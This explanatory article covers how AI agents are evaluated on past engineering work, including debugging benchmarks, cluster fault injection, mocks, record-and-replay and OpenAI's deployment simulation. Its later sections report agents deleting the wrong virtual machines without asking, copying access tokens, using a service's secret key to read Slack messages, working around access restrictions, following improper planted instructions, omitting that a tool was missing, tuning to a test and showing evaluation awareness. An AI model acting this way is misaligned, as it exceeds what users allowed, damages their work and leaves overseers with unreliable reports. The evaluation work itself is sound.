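Some work items don't need the dataset or the cluster. When the task is to explain what went wrong in an experiment, the logs, metrics, settings and code may be enough without rerunning it. These files are also small enough to fit in one container.

OpenAI-Proof Q&A gave the model a container with code and run artifacts and asked it to identify and explain the root cause of a problem. Each of the 20 problems was a research or engineering bottleneck that had delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day, hence the name. Some had affected the outcome of large training runs and product launches. According to OpenAI, the problems included unexpected drops in performance, strange training metrics and subtle bugs in code. OpenAI later withdrew the set because some of the problems were unsolvable.

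The score was the share of 20 problems solved in a single attempt, so each problem was worth five percentage points. GPT-5.2-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in December 2025, but with so few problems, the models could still differ in ability.

Its successor, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, consists of 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5.6 and chose debugging because bugs waste computing time and delay the testing of research ideas, so a model that finds them quickly could greatly speed up research. Solving many of the bugs also requires searching through large amounts of information but no new infrastructure, so OpenAI expects that progress in debugging may be an early sign of progress in research generally. Because they need no new infrastructure, these bugs are also comparatively easy to restore.

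Six tasks in the evaluation concern alignment, that is, whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In these, the model being tested has to rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments that OpenAI's researchers had found in real experiments. It isn't told what to look for, so it must notice that something is wrong without the symptom that a ticket about a slow job would give.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 78.05% corresponds to 32 of 41 bugs. No whole number out of 47 gives that percentage, so the six alignment tasks are probably either among the 41 or outside the main score. If the 41 bugs were a random sample of all such bugs at OpenAI, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 88%, which is wide for a score that the company compares with a threshold.

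The ranking of models has mostly followed their general strength. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Terra improved on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two smaller models that followed Astra in September 2026, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, scored slightly lower than the GPT-5.6 models they replaced, though the difference may be only a bug or two.

### Choosing what goes into the container

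Giving the model only the records that turned out to matter, as with the exported dashboard charts, is a mistake because it makes the task easier. If the container holds only two runs, one healthy and one slow, the model does not have to find them among thousands of old ones.

The other mistake is to include records that the original investigation produced. Suppose the engineer suspected the loader and ran a short test job that reshuffled the files. If the container includes that job's folder, named `reshuffle_test`, the folder's name and results reveal what she suspected and whether she was right. Chat messages and later log entries can reveal the same things. Leaving out everything recorded after the ticket arrived removes all of these.

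But the cut-off also makes the task harder than hers was, because she had the test job's result when she reached her conclusion, and the model has to reach it without that result. The records from before the ticket may fit several explanations. In the data-loader case, slow reads after a restart could mean that the loader was concentrating its reads on a few files or that the storage service had become slower. If the old logs don't name the files, nothing in the container can show which happened, and a careful model would say that it cannot tell.

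An evaluator can detect such cases by giving the container to an engineer who knows the system but not this bug. If the engineer asks for an experiment instead of answering, the records are insufficient. To fix this, the evaluator could store the results of the original test jobs and release each one only when the model asks for that test.

### The experiment that comes next

Diagnosis from records tests whether a model can search a large body of code, read experimental results and connect the two. OpenAI interprets Astra's improvement in much the same way. It does not test whether the model can choose the next experiment and run it, which is a large part of how researchers find causes. An engineer with two explanations and a limited budget has to think of a run that would tell them apart, judge whether it is worth the accelerator time, and notice if it failed for an unrelated reason. She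 loses a day if she guesses wrong, a risk that a model working from saved records doesn't face because it never chooses an experiment.

OpenAI tests some of these skills separately. In NanoGPT, an agent with one Nvidia H100 accelerator has to reduce the time it takes to train a small language model to a target quality. The score is the fraction of the original time saved, which is 72.38% for the best human solution. In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent has the same hardware and five hours to improve an open model on a given test. OpenAI provides a stored collection of public datasets, so the size and access problems hardly arise.

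In both tests, the agent runs experiments and must work with the results. OpenAI saw weaknesses there in GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra that a diagnosis from saved records would be unlikely to reveal. In PostTrainBench Lite, the models often settled on a narrow set of strategies. When OpenAI let them reason for longer, they sometimes tuned their work too closely to the test, which OpenAI calls a poor research decision.

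These tests start from a clean public setup, whereas the diagnosis tasks are valuable because they start from a company experiment that has gone wrong. The tests are also small, and OpenAI notes that success in NanoGPT does not demonstrate an ability to design and operate the largest training runs. To test the engineer's whole job on the data-loader bug, a company would have to give the model her records and let it launch a job on hardware where the fault can occur.

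## Cluster services and accelerators

A model can launch such a job only on a training cluster, a large group of machines whose accelerators work together. A cluster consists of hardware and of services that many teams use at once. An evaluator can copy the services' settings but can't save how busy or healthy the cluster was while the engineer's job ran.

### What a cluster provides

An engineer starts a job by sending the scheduler a specification that gives the number of accelerators, the container image, the time limit and the priority. The scheduler, often Slurm or Kubernetes, decides when the job runs and on which machines. It may stop a low-priority job to make room for an urgent one and restart it later from a checkpoint, so restarts like the one in the data-loader example are routine.

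In the most common arrangement, each of the 512 accelerators processes different examples and calculates how the model's weights should change. The accelerators then average their results over fast network links, and none can start the next step until all have finished. One accelerator waiting for data therefore delays the other 511.

The cluster also has shared storage, which gives every machine the same files, and monitoring, which collects metrics and logs. It also provides secrets, the passwords and access keys that let a job read a dataset or download an image. Old secrets have usually expired and shouldn't be stored in a test environment, so the evaluator has to issue new ones that give access only to her copies of the data.

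If the evaluator forgets to restore a secret or key, the result can look like a real incident. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of faults in cloud software, includes a missing secret and a missing image-download key among its 57 fault types. A model in a badly restored environment may correctly diagnose the evaluator's mistake and never reach the engineer's bug.

### What a record can hold

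Much of a job's setup fits in a few text files: the specification, the environment variables, the image digest, the driver and network settings, and the list of machines. The scheduler's accounting database often records the machines used and the start and end times. An evaluator who collects these files soon after the job ends can request the same setup from a cluster later.

Other users' load is much harder to recreate. Suppose the storage service can deliver 300 GB a second and the training job reads 200. The job runs at full speed when other teams read 50 but slows down when they read 150. A metrics chart may preserve the 150 figure, but to recreate those conditions the evaluator has to generate the traffic herself, and its effect depends on which files the other teams were reading.

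Faulty hardware gets repaired or thrown away, so if an engineer spent two days tracing wrong numbers to one chip, probably only the records of her search remain. Waiting for a new failure isn't practical on a small machine. If an accelerator fails on average once in 50,000 hours (an assumed rate), a job on 512 of them would average one failure about every four days, and a job on eight would average one about every 260 days.

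Companies also retire generations of chips. A job that ran out of memory on a 40 GB accelerator will run on one with 80 GB. The evaluator can limit PyTorch to half the memory, which reproduces the crash but not the old chip's speed.

Timing causes some of the most difficult bugs. For example, two processes may write to the same file, and the job fails only if one is a few milliseconds late. Faster chips, or even an extra line of logging, can make the failure disappear. Once the evaluator knows the cause, she can force the failure by adding a delay. She should put it in the network or the storage service, because a delay in the code would show the model where to look.

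### Why the same job gives different numbers

Even on the same machines with the same software, two runs of a training job rarely end with identical weights. The main reason is that computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In the 32-bit format common in machine learning, numbers near 100 million are eight apart, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again, and subtracting 100 million then leaves 0. Subtracting the 100 million before adding the 1 gives 1 instead.

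An accelerator adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and for some operations the order of addition depends on which thread finishes first. The sums therefore differ in their last digits from run to run. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so these differences grow. After enough steps, the models from two runs give visibly different answers, although their overall quality is usually similar.

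Software adds further variation. Some libraries time several methods at the start of a job and keep the fastest, which may differ between runs. Changing the number of machines changes the order in which the accelerators average their results. If several processes load data and the program takes whichever batch is ready first, the order of the examples varies from run to run.

PyTorch has a setting that allows only operations with repeatable results and raises an error when an operation has no repeatable version. Together with fixed random seeds, it can make runs match exactly on the same hardware and software. It usually slows the job down, does not guarantee the same numbers on another type of chip, and can hide a bug that depended on the order of operations.

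Variation between runs matters most when a bug makes results only slightly worse. Suppose a bug lowers a model's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and accuracy varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the model under test finds the right repair and compares one run before it with one run after, the repaired version will look worse about one time in seven. Detecting the improvement with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes roughly seven runs of each version. The original engineer may have had twenty old runs for comparison, so the task is much harder in an environment with one old run and enough budget for one new one.

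### Smaller runs

The cheapest substitute for a large cluster is to run on a small part of it. A run on eight accelerators uses the same code and packages and preserves every bug that does not depend on scale, including many ordinary crashes. However, it removes the load that a full-size run puts on the resources the accelerators share.

The evaluator can sometimes restore that pressure by slowing the shared part down. In the data-loader example, suppose each of 512 processes reads 0.4 GB a second, and after the restart they all read from one storage server that can deliver 10 GB a second. Together they need about 20 times what the server can supply. Eight processes need only 3.2 GB a second, which the server can easily deliver. If the evaluator limits the server to 0.16 GB a second, demand is again about 20 times supply, and the accelerators sit idle as they did before.

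Some faults depend on the number of processes rather than a ratio. If every process opens a connection to every other, 512 processes need 130,816 connections and eight need 28, so a limit on open connections can stop the large job without affecting the small one.

Another method is to run all 512 reading processes on machines without accelerators and replace each training step with a pause of the same length. The storage service then receives nearly the original pattern of reads at a small fraction of the cost. But this works only because the evaluator already knows that the fault lies between the loader and the storage. A model given a real loader and a fake training step can infer this from the setup and skip much of the engineer's search.

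### Saving a running job

Someone who catches a job in the middle of a failure can save its running programs. On Linux, CRIU writes a process's memory, open files and other state to disk and later restarts the process from the same point. CRIU can't save the accelerator's memory alone, so Nvidia's cuda-checkpoint pauses the process's work on the accelerator and copies that memory into the machine's ordinary memory, where CRIU can save it. To restore the job, the evaluator reverses these steps on a chip of the same type.

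The checkpoints that training programs write hold only what the program needs to continue. A saved process also contains the state of a job that has stopped responding, including which function each thread was waiting in. If a bug takes three weeks of training to appear, restoring a saved process can start the evaluation a minute before the failure.

The method takes a lot of storage and coordination at scale. An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a full copy of the memory of 512 H100s takes up to 41 TB, about 50 times the 840 GB training checkpoint for a 70-billion-weight model. All the machines must pause in a mutually consistent state, and the fast network connections between them need separate handling. Connections to the storage service and the scheduler no longer work after a restore. The copy also includes any secrets the job had in memory. The method can only be used if someone made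 a copy while the original job was running.

### Building a small cluster and breaking it

An evaluator can also set up a new cluster with the same software and deliberately cause the fault (fault injection). Kubernetes has mature tools for this. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes one such tool, Chaos Mesh, which can stop programs, disturb the network or disks, and shift the clock. Engineers built these tools to check whether a system survives a fault, so an evaluator has to add a way to score how a model responds to one.

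Injected faults often fail to cause an incident, because modern clusters repair themselves. Wang and colleagues give the example of marking one machine as unavailable to certain programs, which the scheduler then starts on another machine. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025), only 1,430 of 9,152 injections (16%) became validated failures, all of which noticeably affected users.

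Wang and colleagues kept 754 of 800 planned faults, largely because their method corrects failed injections, while the other method discards them. One language model writes the plan, a second carries it out on a clean cluster, and a third checks that the fault is active and has the expected symptoms. If the check fails, the first model gets a report and can revise the plan up to three times. Correcting a failed injection suits a past work item better than discarding it, because the evaluator wants to reproduce one particular fault and can't replace it with an easier one.

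Accelerator faults are harder to imitate than a stopped program. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites SASSIFI, a tool that injects brief hardware errors into a graphics processor's calculations. The paper criticises several earlier methods because they work only in software and do not model how a fault spreads from the hardware through the firmware and management software to the scheduler. In the example, the slow job's problem spread in a similar way, from the loader's code through the storage service to the accelerators.

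For tasks that involve only the scheduler, almost the entire cluster can be simulated. A tool named KWOK creates thousands of simulated machines, and a real Kubernetes scheduler assigns jobs to them as it would to real ones. This is enough to test why a job is stuck in the queue, but the jobs' code never runs.

| Substitute | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller run | Code, packages, bugs that do not depend on size | Shared load, rare hardware failures, limits that only many processes reach |
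| Saved process and accelerator memory | The exact state of the programs at one moment | Network connections, other users, any chip of a different type |
| Recorded logs and metrics | What the monitoring measured during the real incident | The chance to try a repair or measure anything new |
| Small cluster with injected faults | A running system that responds to the model's actions | The original cause, scale and surroundings of the incident |

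### Diagnosing incidents from saved records

Researchers have tested models on cluster incidents using both recorded and running systems. Most of this work concerns web services, where a failure in one program causes errors in another and the model has to find the root cause.

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) uses 335 failures from three companies' software systems, with more than 68 GB of logs, metrics and traces (records of how each request passed from one program to the next). A model gets credit only if every part of its answer, such as the faulty component and the reason for the failure, is correct. In January 2025 the best result was 11.34%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an agent program made for the task. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page, which collects results from elsewhere, lists only Claude Opus 4.6, at 34.9%. According to *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for faults in data pipelines, strong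 models still solve well under half of the cases.

In OpenRCA, the model searches a fixed set of files, whereas in Cloud-OpsBench it starts with a report of the symptom and has to choose what to look at, as an engineer does. To build the cases, Wang and colleagues inject each fault into a real four-machine Kubernetes cluster that runs a demo shop or train-booking site. After confirming the fault, they run 12 diagnostic tools on everything in the affected system and save the responses. During the test, the model's commands return these saved responses. Each case has an average of 599 saved responses for the shop and 1,708 for the booking site, and the larger cases take up about 9 MB each.

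Every model therefore investigates the same incident, but it can see only the saved responses. A query outside the saved set returns an error or an empty result, and a model may take an empty result as evidence that a service logged nothing. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping a case only if the saved responses contain every fact needed for the diagnosis. They can check this because they caused the fault themselves, whereas an evaluator who saves the records of a live incident does not yet know which facts matter.

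On average, 11 models named both the faulty component and the type of fault in 59% of cases for the shop and 49% for the booking site. The best scores were 78% and 68%. The models received a list of possible components and fault types, which an engineer with a new incident does not have. Wang and colleagues found that the models had particular difficulty with performance faults and bugs in application code. The data-loader bug is both, and it closely resembles one of the benchmark's fault types, a program that reads files excessively.

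Correct diagnoses often came without a thorough investigation. For each case, Wang and colleagues list the facts that connect the symptom to the cause, and allow different routes to each fact. In one booking-site case, users report failed payments. A thorough agent would look up which services the payment service depends on, check the order service's logs, and find that the database is rejecting all writes. GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without collecting all the required facts in 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the booking-site cases.

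*DataTrace* cites similar evidence from other work. OpenRCA's successor found many correct answers that the model's evidence did not support. A study of coding agents found that, depending on the model, 0.5% to 23.2% of runs that passed their tests had reached the repair in a chaotic or unverified way. An evaluator who checks only whether a model named the engineer's cause will therefore give some credit for guesses. Guessing is easier when an environment has few components and one obvious candidate cause, as hastily restored environments typically do.

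### Diagnosing incidents on running systems

Saved records can't show what happens after a repair. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark on running clusters, argues that fixed datasets are fundamentally limited because a model can't probe the system repeatedly or try to fix it. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang and colleagues partly address the first problem by letting models choose their own queries, but they deliberately leave out repairs.

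AIOpsLab, from Microsoft Research, runs real services for each test. It sets up the services, injects a fault, generates user traffic and exports the resulting logs and metrics, according to *RIVA* (2026), which uses it to test a method for detecting wrong settings. *AOI* (2026) counts 86 tasks, of which 32 involve detecting a fault, 28 locating it, 13 finding its cause and 13 repairing it. *AOI* also collects 37 failed attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. If each came from a different task, that model failed at least 43% of the tasks.

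IBM's ITBench also covers incidents on Kubernetes clusters. On a 2026 leaderboard based on it, Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 47% at $5.38 per task. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model, scored 37% at $0.14 per task. Evaluators can package such incidents as saved records, so these scores may not measure work on a live system.

| Benchmark | What the model investigates | Can it try a repair? | Published results |
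|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | 335 real failures, through saved logs, metrics and traces | No | Best score 11.3% in January 2025; 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 |
| Cloud-OpsBench | 754 injected faults, through saved responses of 12 tools | No | Best scores 78% and 68% on its two applications |
| AIOpsLab | 86 tasks on running clusters | Yes | At least 37 failed attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| ITBench | Incidents on Kubernetes clusters | Yes, when run live | Best score 47% on one 2026 leaderboard |

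The percentages do not show which kind of environment is harder, because the faults, scoring and models all differ. None of these papers ran the same incidents both live and from records with the same models, which is the experiment an evaluator would want.

Models are harder to compare fairly on a running system. Wang and colleagues point out that the same injected fault can be severe in one run and mild in the next, depending on traffic, free resources and which requests are retrying. If two models face the fault in separate runs, part of the difference between their scores may come from the system. Repeating the runs averages this out, but each repetition requires a clean cluster, a warm-up period, a new injection and a check that the fault took hold.

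*SRE-Marathon* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its agents operate a live system continuously, with overlapping faults, some of which arrive through ordinary software updates. The benchmark records each run and computes the score from the sealed recording, so scoring the same run again gives the same result. Two agents can still meet different conditions.

These benchmarks also lack accelerators, the hardware that matters most in AI research. The machines in Wang and colleagues' cluster have eight virtual processors and 16 GB of memory each, and the benchmark's published list of faults includes no accelerator faults. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) is an exception, since it applies diagnosis methods from web services to language models running on graphics processors. A high score on a web shop benchmark is weak evidence that a model could diagnose a slow training job, where the only symptom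 may be a metric slightly lower than the day before.

### The hardware in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's current tests of AI self-improvement mostly don't require restoring a cluster. The 41 bugs in its debugging test need no new infrastructure, and the tests that involve training or chip programming run newly written tasks on present-day hardware.

KernelGen 1P tests whether a model can write fast kernels for OpenAI's own chips. A kernel here is a small program that performs one operation on an accelerator, such as multiplying two matrices. OpenAI gives the agent a development environment, reference material, a program that measures speed, and tests for correctness. The agent must write a correct kernel that runs faster than a baseline. It gets no credit for tricks such as running the calculation on the CPU or faking the measured time.

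The development environment is the part of KernelGen that outsiders could not recreate, because it depends on hardware and manuals that only OpenAI and its partners have. OpenAI's safety document does not specify which chip the test uses, or whether the kernels run on physical chips or in a simulator. The chip is probably Jalapeño, for which OpenAI published measurements in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not design it for training. If KernelGen uses Jalapeño, it measures skill at making finished models answer faster, which is only one part of research engineering.

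GPT-6 Astra performs strongly on KernelGen, while the smaller GPT-6 Sol scores lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. Since models may know little about a private chip from public text, the reference material matters a lot. When OpenAI moves to the second-generation chip that Axios describes, it will have to keep some of the old chips for the test or build a new test whose scores it can't compare with the old ones.

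In NanoGPT, the best human score of 72.38% means training the small model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. The score compares two training times, so it depends on the state of the single H100 that the agent gets. If the baseline takes 60 minutes and the agent's version takes 30, the score is 50%. If the agent's version runs on a machine that is 5% slower, it takes 31.5 minutes and scores 47.5%. Measuring both versions on the same machine removes most of this error.

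OpenAI does not treat NanoGPT as evidence that a model could run the largest training jobs, largely because NanoGPT runs on a single accelerator. There are no delays from synchronizing 512 accelerators, and the agent doesn't have to handle a failed machine or decide whether to restart a run that has already used weeks of computing time. The same restriction applies to PostTrainBench Lite and its 12 combinations of model and target test.

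### What full hardware would cost

Evaluators use so little of the original hardware because it is expensive. Suppose a company wants to test a model on 50 past work items like the slow data loader, and each attempt runs on 512 accelerators for eight hours. One attempt uses 512 × 8 = 4,096 accelerator-hours, which costs $8,192 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Five attempts per item makes 250 attempts, so testing one model costs 250 × $8,192 = $2,048,000.

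The total is proportional to every factor, so it would be about $4.1 million at $4 an hour, or for two models. Running 250 eight-hour attempts one after another on a single block of 512 accelerators would take 83 days, which is too slow for a company that has to decide within weeks whether a new model has crossed a safety threshold. For comparison, one pass through PostTrainBench Lite needs 12 five-hour runs on one chip, or 60 accelerator-hours, which cost $120 at $2 an hour.

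Much of the $2 million would pay for idle accelerators. A model spends a large part of its time reading code and logs, and if its test jobs run for only two of the eight hours, the accelerators sit idle for the other six. The evaluator can instead give the model a small machine and let it send jobs to a shared queue, as the engineer did. If each attempt uses eight accelerators for eight hours and all 512 for a single half-hour check, it needs 64 + 256 = 320 accelerator-hours, and the whole test costs $160,000.

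A single half-hour check is enough for the data loader, since the slowdown appears within minutes of a restart, but not for a bug that appears only after a week of training. The queue also lets other users' jobs affect the results again, because a model whose job waits three hours has less time left than one whose job starts at once. Stopping the clock while a job waits removes this difference, provided the evaluator does so for every model.

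## Replacing missing services with recorded or simulated responses

Besides the cluster, an engineer relies on services for looking up information, such as the metrics dashboard, code search, the ticket system and company chat. Evaluators usually replace these services with substitutes, although most are still running when somebody turns her work into a test and could be connected to the test environment.

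### Why tests run without live services

A live service returns current data, so if a model checks how busy the storage service is today, the result won't show how busy it was on the afternoon when the data loader slowed down. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the company's research on simulated tools, gives web searches and local files as examples of resources that change constantly.

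Live services can also contain the solution, for example in comments the engineer added to the ticket after her repair. Excluding everything written after the ticket arrived works only if the service records the date of each edit, and many services keep only the latest version of a page.

An agent with live access can also do damage. In its safety document for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a case from its staff's use of the model. A user had authorised the agent to delete three remote virtual machines. When the agent could not find machines with those names, it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some uncommitted work might be lost. In another case, when a job could not read its cloud files, the agent searched hidden folders for access tokens and copied them to a different machine. *Predicting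 LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) points out that running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harms that a safety test tries to predict.

Even harmless actions spoil a comparison between models. If the first model restarts the job or adds a note to the ticket, the second one starts from a different situation.

### Hand-written mocks

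A mock is a small program that accepts the same commands as the missing service and returns prepared answers. For the data-loader task, an evaluator could write a mock scheduler with a `submit` command that returns a job number and a `status` command that reports the job as queued, then as running a minute later. Such a program takes an afternoon to write, needs very little compute and responds to every model in the same way.

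A simple mock is enough when the test concerns one narrow behaviour. OpenAI used one to test how agents react to messages from other agents. The agent had a browsing task and no internet connection, but it could reach a simulated message board stored in the browser's cache. OpenAI had filled the board with improper instructions, such as requests for private information. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the setup to draw out this behaviour, so it knew what the agents were likely to do.

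When diagnosing a failure, an agent may run many commands that the original engineer did not. Suppose it suspects a faulty network switch and queries the mock scheduler for the machines that ran the job. The original engineer never made this query, so the mock's author didn't implement the command, and the agent gets an error.

An error returned by a mock can lower some models' scores more than others'. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents encountered a restriction in a simulated workplace, such as an "access denied" message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wants its models to respect such restrictions, so it counts the workarounds as failures. But if the restriction appears only because a mock is incomplete, a model that respects restrictions more often may give up sooner and solve fewer tasks. An evaluator can reduce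 this effect by having the mock report that the command does not exist in the test environment, instead of denying access.

Some models also fail to report that a tool is missing. OpenAI gave models a task that would normally need a search tool and made the tool unavailable. At maximum effort, Sol failed to mention this in its final message about ten times as often as Astra. A grader who reads only the final answer could miss that a diagnosis was a guess.

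A mock can also respond incorrectly to a valid repair. Its author might write a rule that the job speeds up when the loader resumes each process from its own place, as in the engineer's repair. If the agent instead reshuffles the files after each restart, it has also solved the problem, but the simulated job stays slow.

### Record-and-replay

Record-and-replay stores each request to a service with its response, and returns that response when the same request comes again. The responses are real, so they include odd details that the author of a mock would probably leave out, such as one machine that reports its readings late. Somebody must have recorded the traffic during the original work, or soon enough afterwards that the service still returned the same responses.

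The main difficulty is deciding when two requests are the same. The replay program has to ignore parts that always differ, such as access tokens and request numbers, and compare the parts that affect the response. If the engineer asked the dashboard for read speeds between 14:00 and 15:00, one value per minute, and the agent asks for 13:30 to 15:30, one value every five minutes, the recording contains half of what the agent wants, but no stored request matches.

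When no stored response matches a request, the program can return an error, which leaves the agent in the same position as a gap in a mock would. It can return the closest stored response, which was recorded for a different request and may mislead the agent. Or it can forward the request to the live service, which brings back the problems that led the evaluator to disconnect it. For a dashboard, it is better to store the underlying readings and run a small copy of the dashboard program on them, so that the agent can ask for any period the readings cover.

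As with the exported charts, the choice of recordings can reveal the answer, for example if only one of forty storage servers returns any data. The evaluator can avoid this by also recording responses to many queries the engineer never ran, as Cloud-OpsBench does.

Replay works poorly for anything the agent can change. For example, suppose a job is slow because of a faulty loader, and the recording contains its low read speed. After the agent repairs the loader and restarts the job, the replay program still returns the low speed, and the agent may discard a correct repair.

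### A language model that writes the response

A tool simulator is a language model that writes the response a missing tool would have given. It receives the agent's request, a description of the tool and the history of the run so far. It can respond to any request, and the history lets it keep later responses consistent with earlier ones.

A language model that simulates a service makes up data it was not given. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an airline booking agent looks up a customer. The simulator has the customer's reservation but no customer record, so it makes up an email address, a date of birth, a home address and a credit card. These inventions do no harm in a training exercise as long as they stay the same. But if an agent were diagnosing a fault, an invented reading that showed a slow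 network would lead it to investigate a problem that never existed.

| Substitute | Request that the engineer also made | Request that she never made | Request after the agent has changed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written mock | Prepared answer | Error, unless the author foresaw it | Follows the author's rules, if there are any |
| Record-and-replay | The real response | Error, or the closest stored response | The old response, as if nothing had changed |
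| Tool simulator | The real response if the simulator has it, otherwise a plausible one | Plausible, possibly false | Plausible, but correct only if the simulator predicts the effect of the change |

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI combines recordings with a tool simulator in a method named deployment simulation, which forecasts how often a new model will misbehave once people use it. The basic version covers chat and works as follows:

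1. The researchers sample recent conversations between users and an existing model.
2. They keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and delete everything after it.
3. The new model writes the next response.
4. Another language model checks each response for particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of flagged responses is the forecast.
5. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

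The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but some were off by much more. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, and estimate that with a perfect test environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main difference was a separate pipeline for generating responses, which they have since fixed.

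Coding agents are harder to simulate because one run can include hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, networks and services. To test the method on them, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 runs from employees' work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They sampled these at random from the runs whose complete code state had survived. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. GPT-5.5 redid the final turn, meaning everything the agent did in response to the user's last message, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

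The simulator received four aids:

- **The original run.** If GPT-5.5 makes a call that GPT-5.4 also made, the simulator can return the recorded result. For a similar call, it can adapt the recorded result. The original run also helps it reproduce failures such as a service that was briefly down, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.
- **The code as it stood at the time**, in a container, including files that the employee had not committed. The simulator can run commands there and return the real output, as long as they need no network or outside service.
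- **A database of tool calls and responses from other conversations**, which it can search to see what a tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services**, from which it can work out what a request would probably have returned.

The first of these aids is essentially record-and-replay, and it has the same limit. Williams and colleagues note that it helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. The simulator then has to rely on the other three aids.

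### How often a judge picks the simulated run

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the conversation so far and two versions of the final turn in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all four.

The target is 50% because a judge who can't tell the simulated version from the real one has to guess, and will choose the simulated one half the time. A win rate of 70% would be worse, since it would mean the simulated versions differed from the real ones in some way the judge mistook for realism, such as tidier output.

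The researchers also tested the aids separately and in combination. In their chart, each aid appeared to raise the win rate on its own and the gains to add up. An evaluator who has only some of the aids, such as the old code but no record of the original run, can therefore still expect some benefit.

The 49.5% win rate may partly reflect the simulator's adaptation to that judge, because agents had improved the simulator's instructions over eight rounds, alternating with improvements to the judge's. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used a similar simulator with GPT-5.6 Sol itself as the judge, and the simulated version won only 42% of the time. A stronger judge may notice more differences. The two versions also came from different models, so a judge could sometimes recognise the newer model's habits even if every tool response were perfect. A win rate below 50% therefore does not show how much of the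 difference comes from the tools.

Two other results support the method. When GPT-5.4 redid its own runs with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in real traffic, though only just within the margin of error. In a simulation that started partly from employees' work with a pre-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, Sol took seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of Sol.

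### The simulation of GPT-6 Astra

To evaluate GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own staff. Each task included at least one tool call, and OpenAI could recover its conversation and workspace state. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each generated a new final turn for every task, and a monitor graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

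Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), 53% fewer than Sol's 73 (0.135%). If both models misbehaved equally often, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, although its total was lower.

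The monitor flagged neither model at severity 4, the level reserved for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. With no cases in 54,218 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000, at 95% confidence and assuming the monitor misses nothing. For chat, OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

The simulated turn won 42.6% of comparisons against the original, with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge. OpenAI also checked the model's written reasoning for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that it believes it is being tested. These signs appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs, 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original runs.

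The gap between 9.6% and 0.76% does not measure how unrealistic the simulation was, because several different models produced the original runs and Astra may mention tests more often than they do. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs in its own environments, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to know how often Astra mentions tests in real work. When OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at severity 3.

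OpenAI considers the 42.6% win rate more informative about evaluation awareness than the 9.6%. But the judge compares two versions side by side, while Astra sees only its own run and has to decide whether anything in it looks wrong. The judge could fail to tell the versions apart on average even if a few simulated responses contained errors obvious enough to alert Astra.

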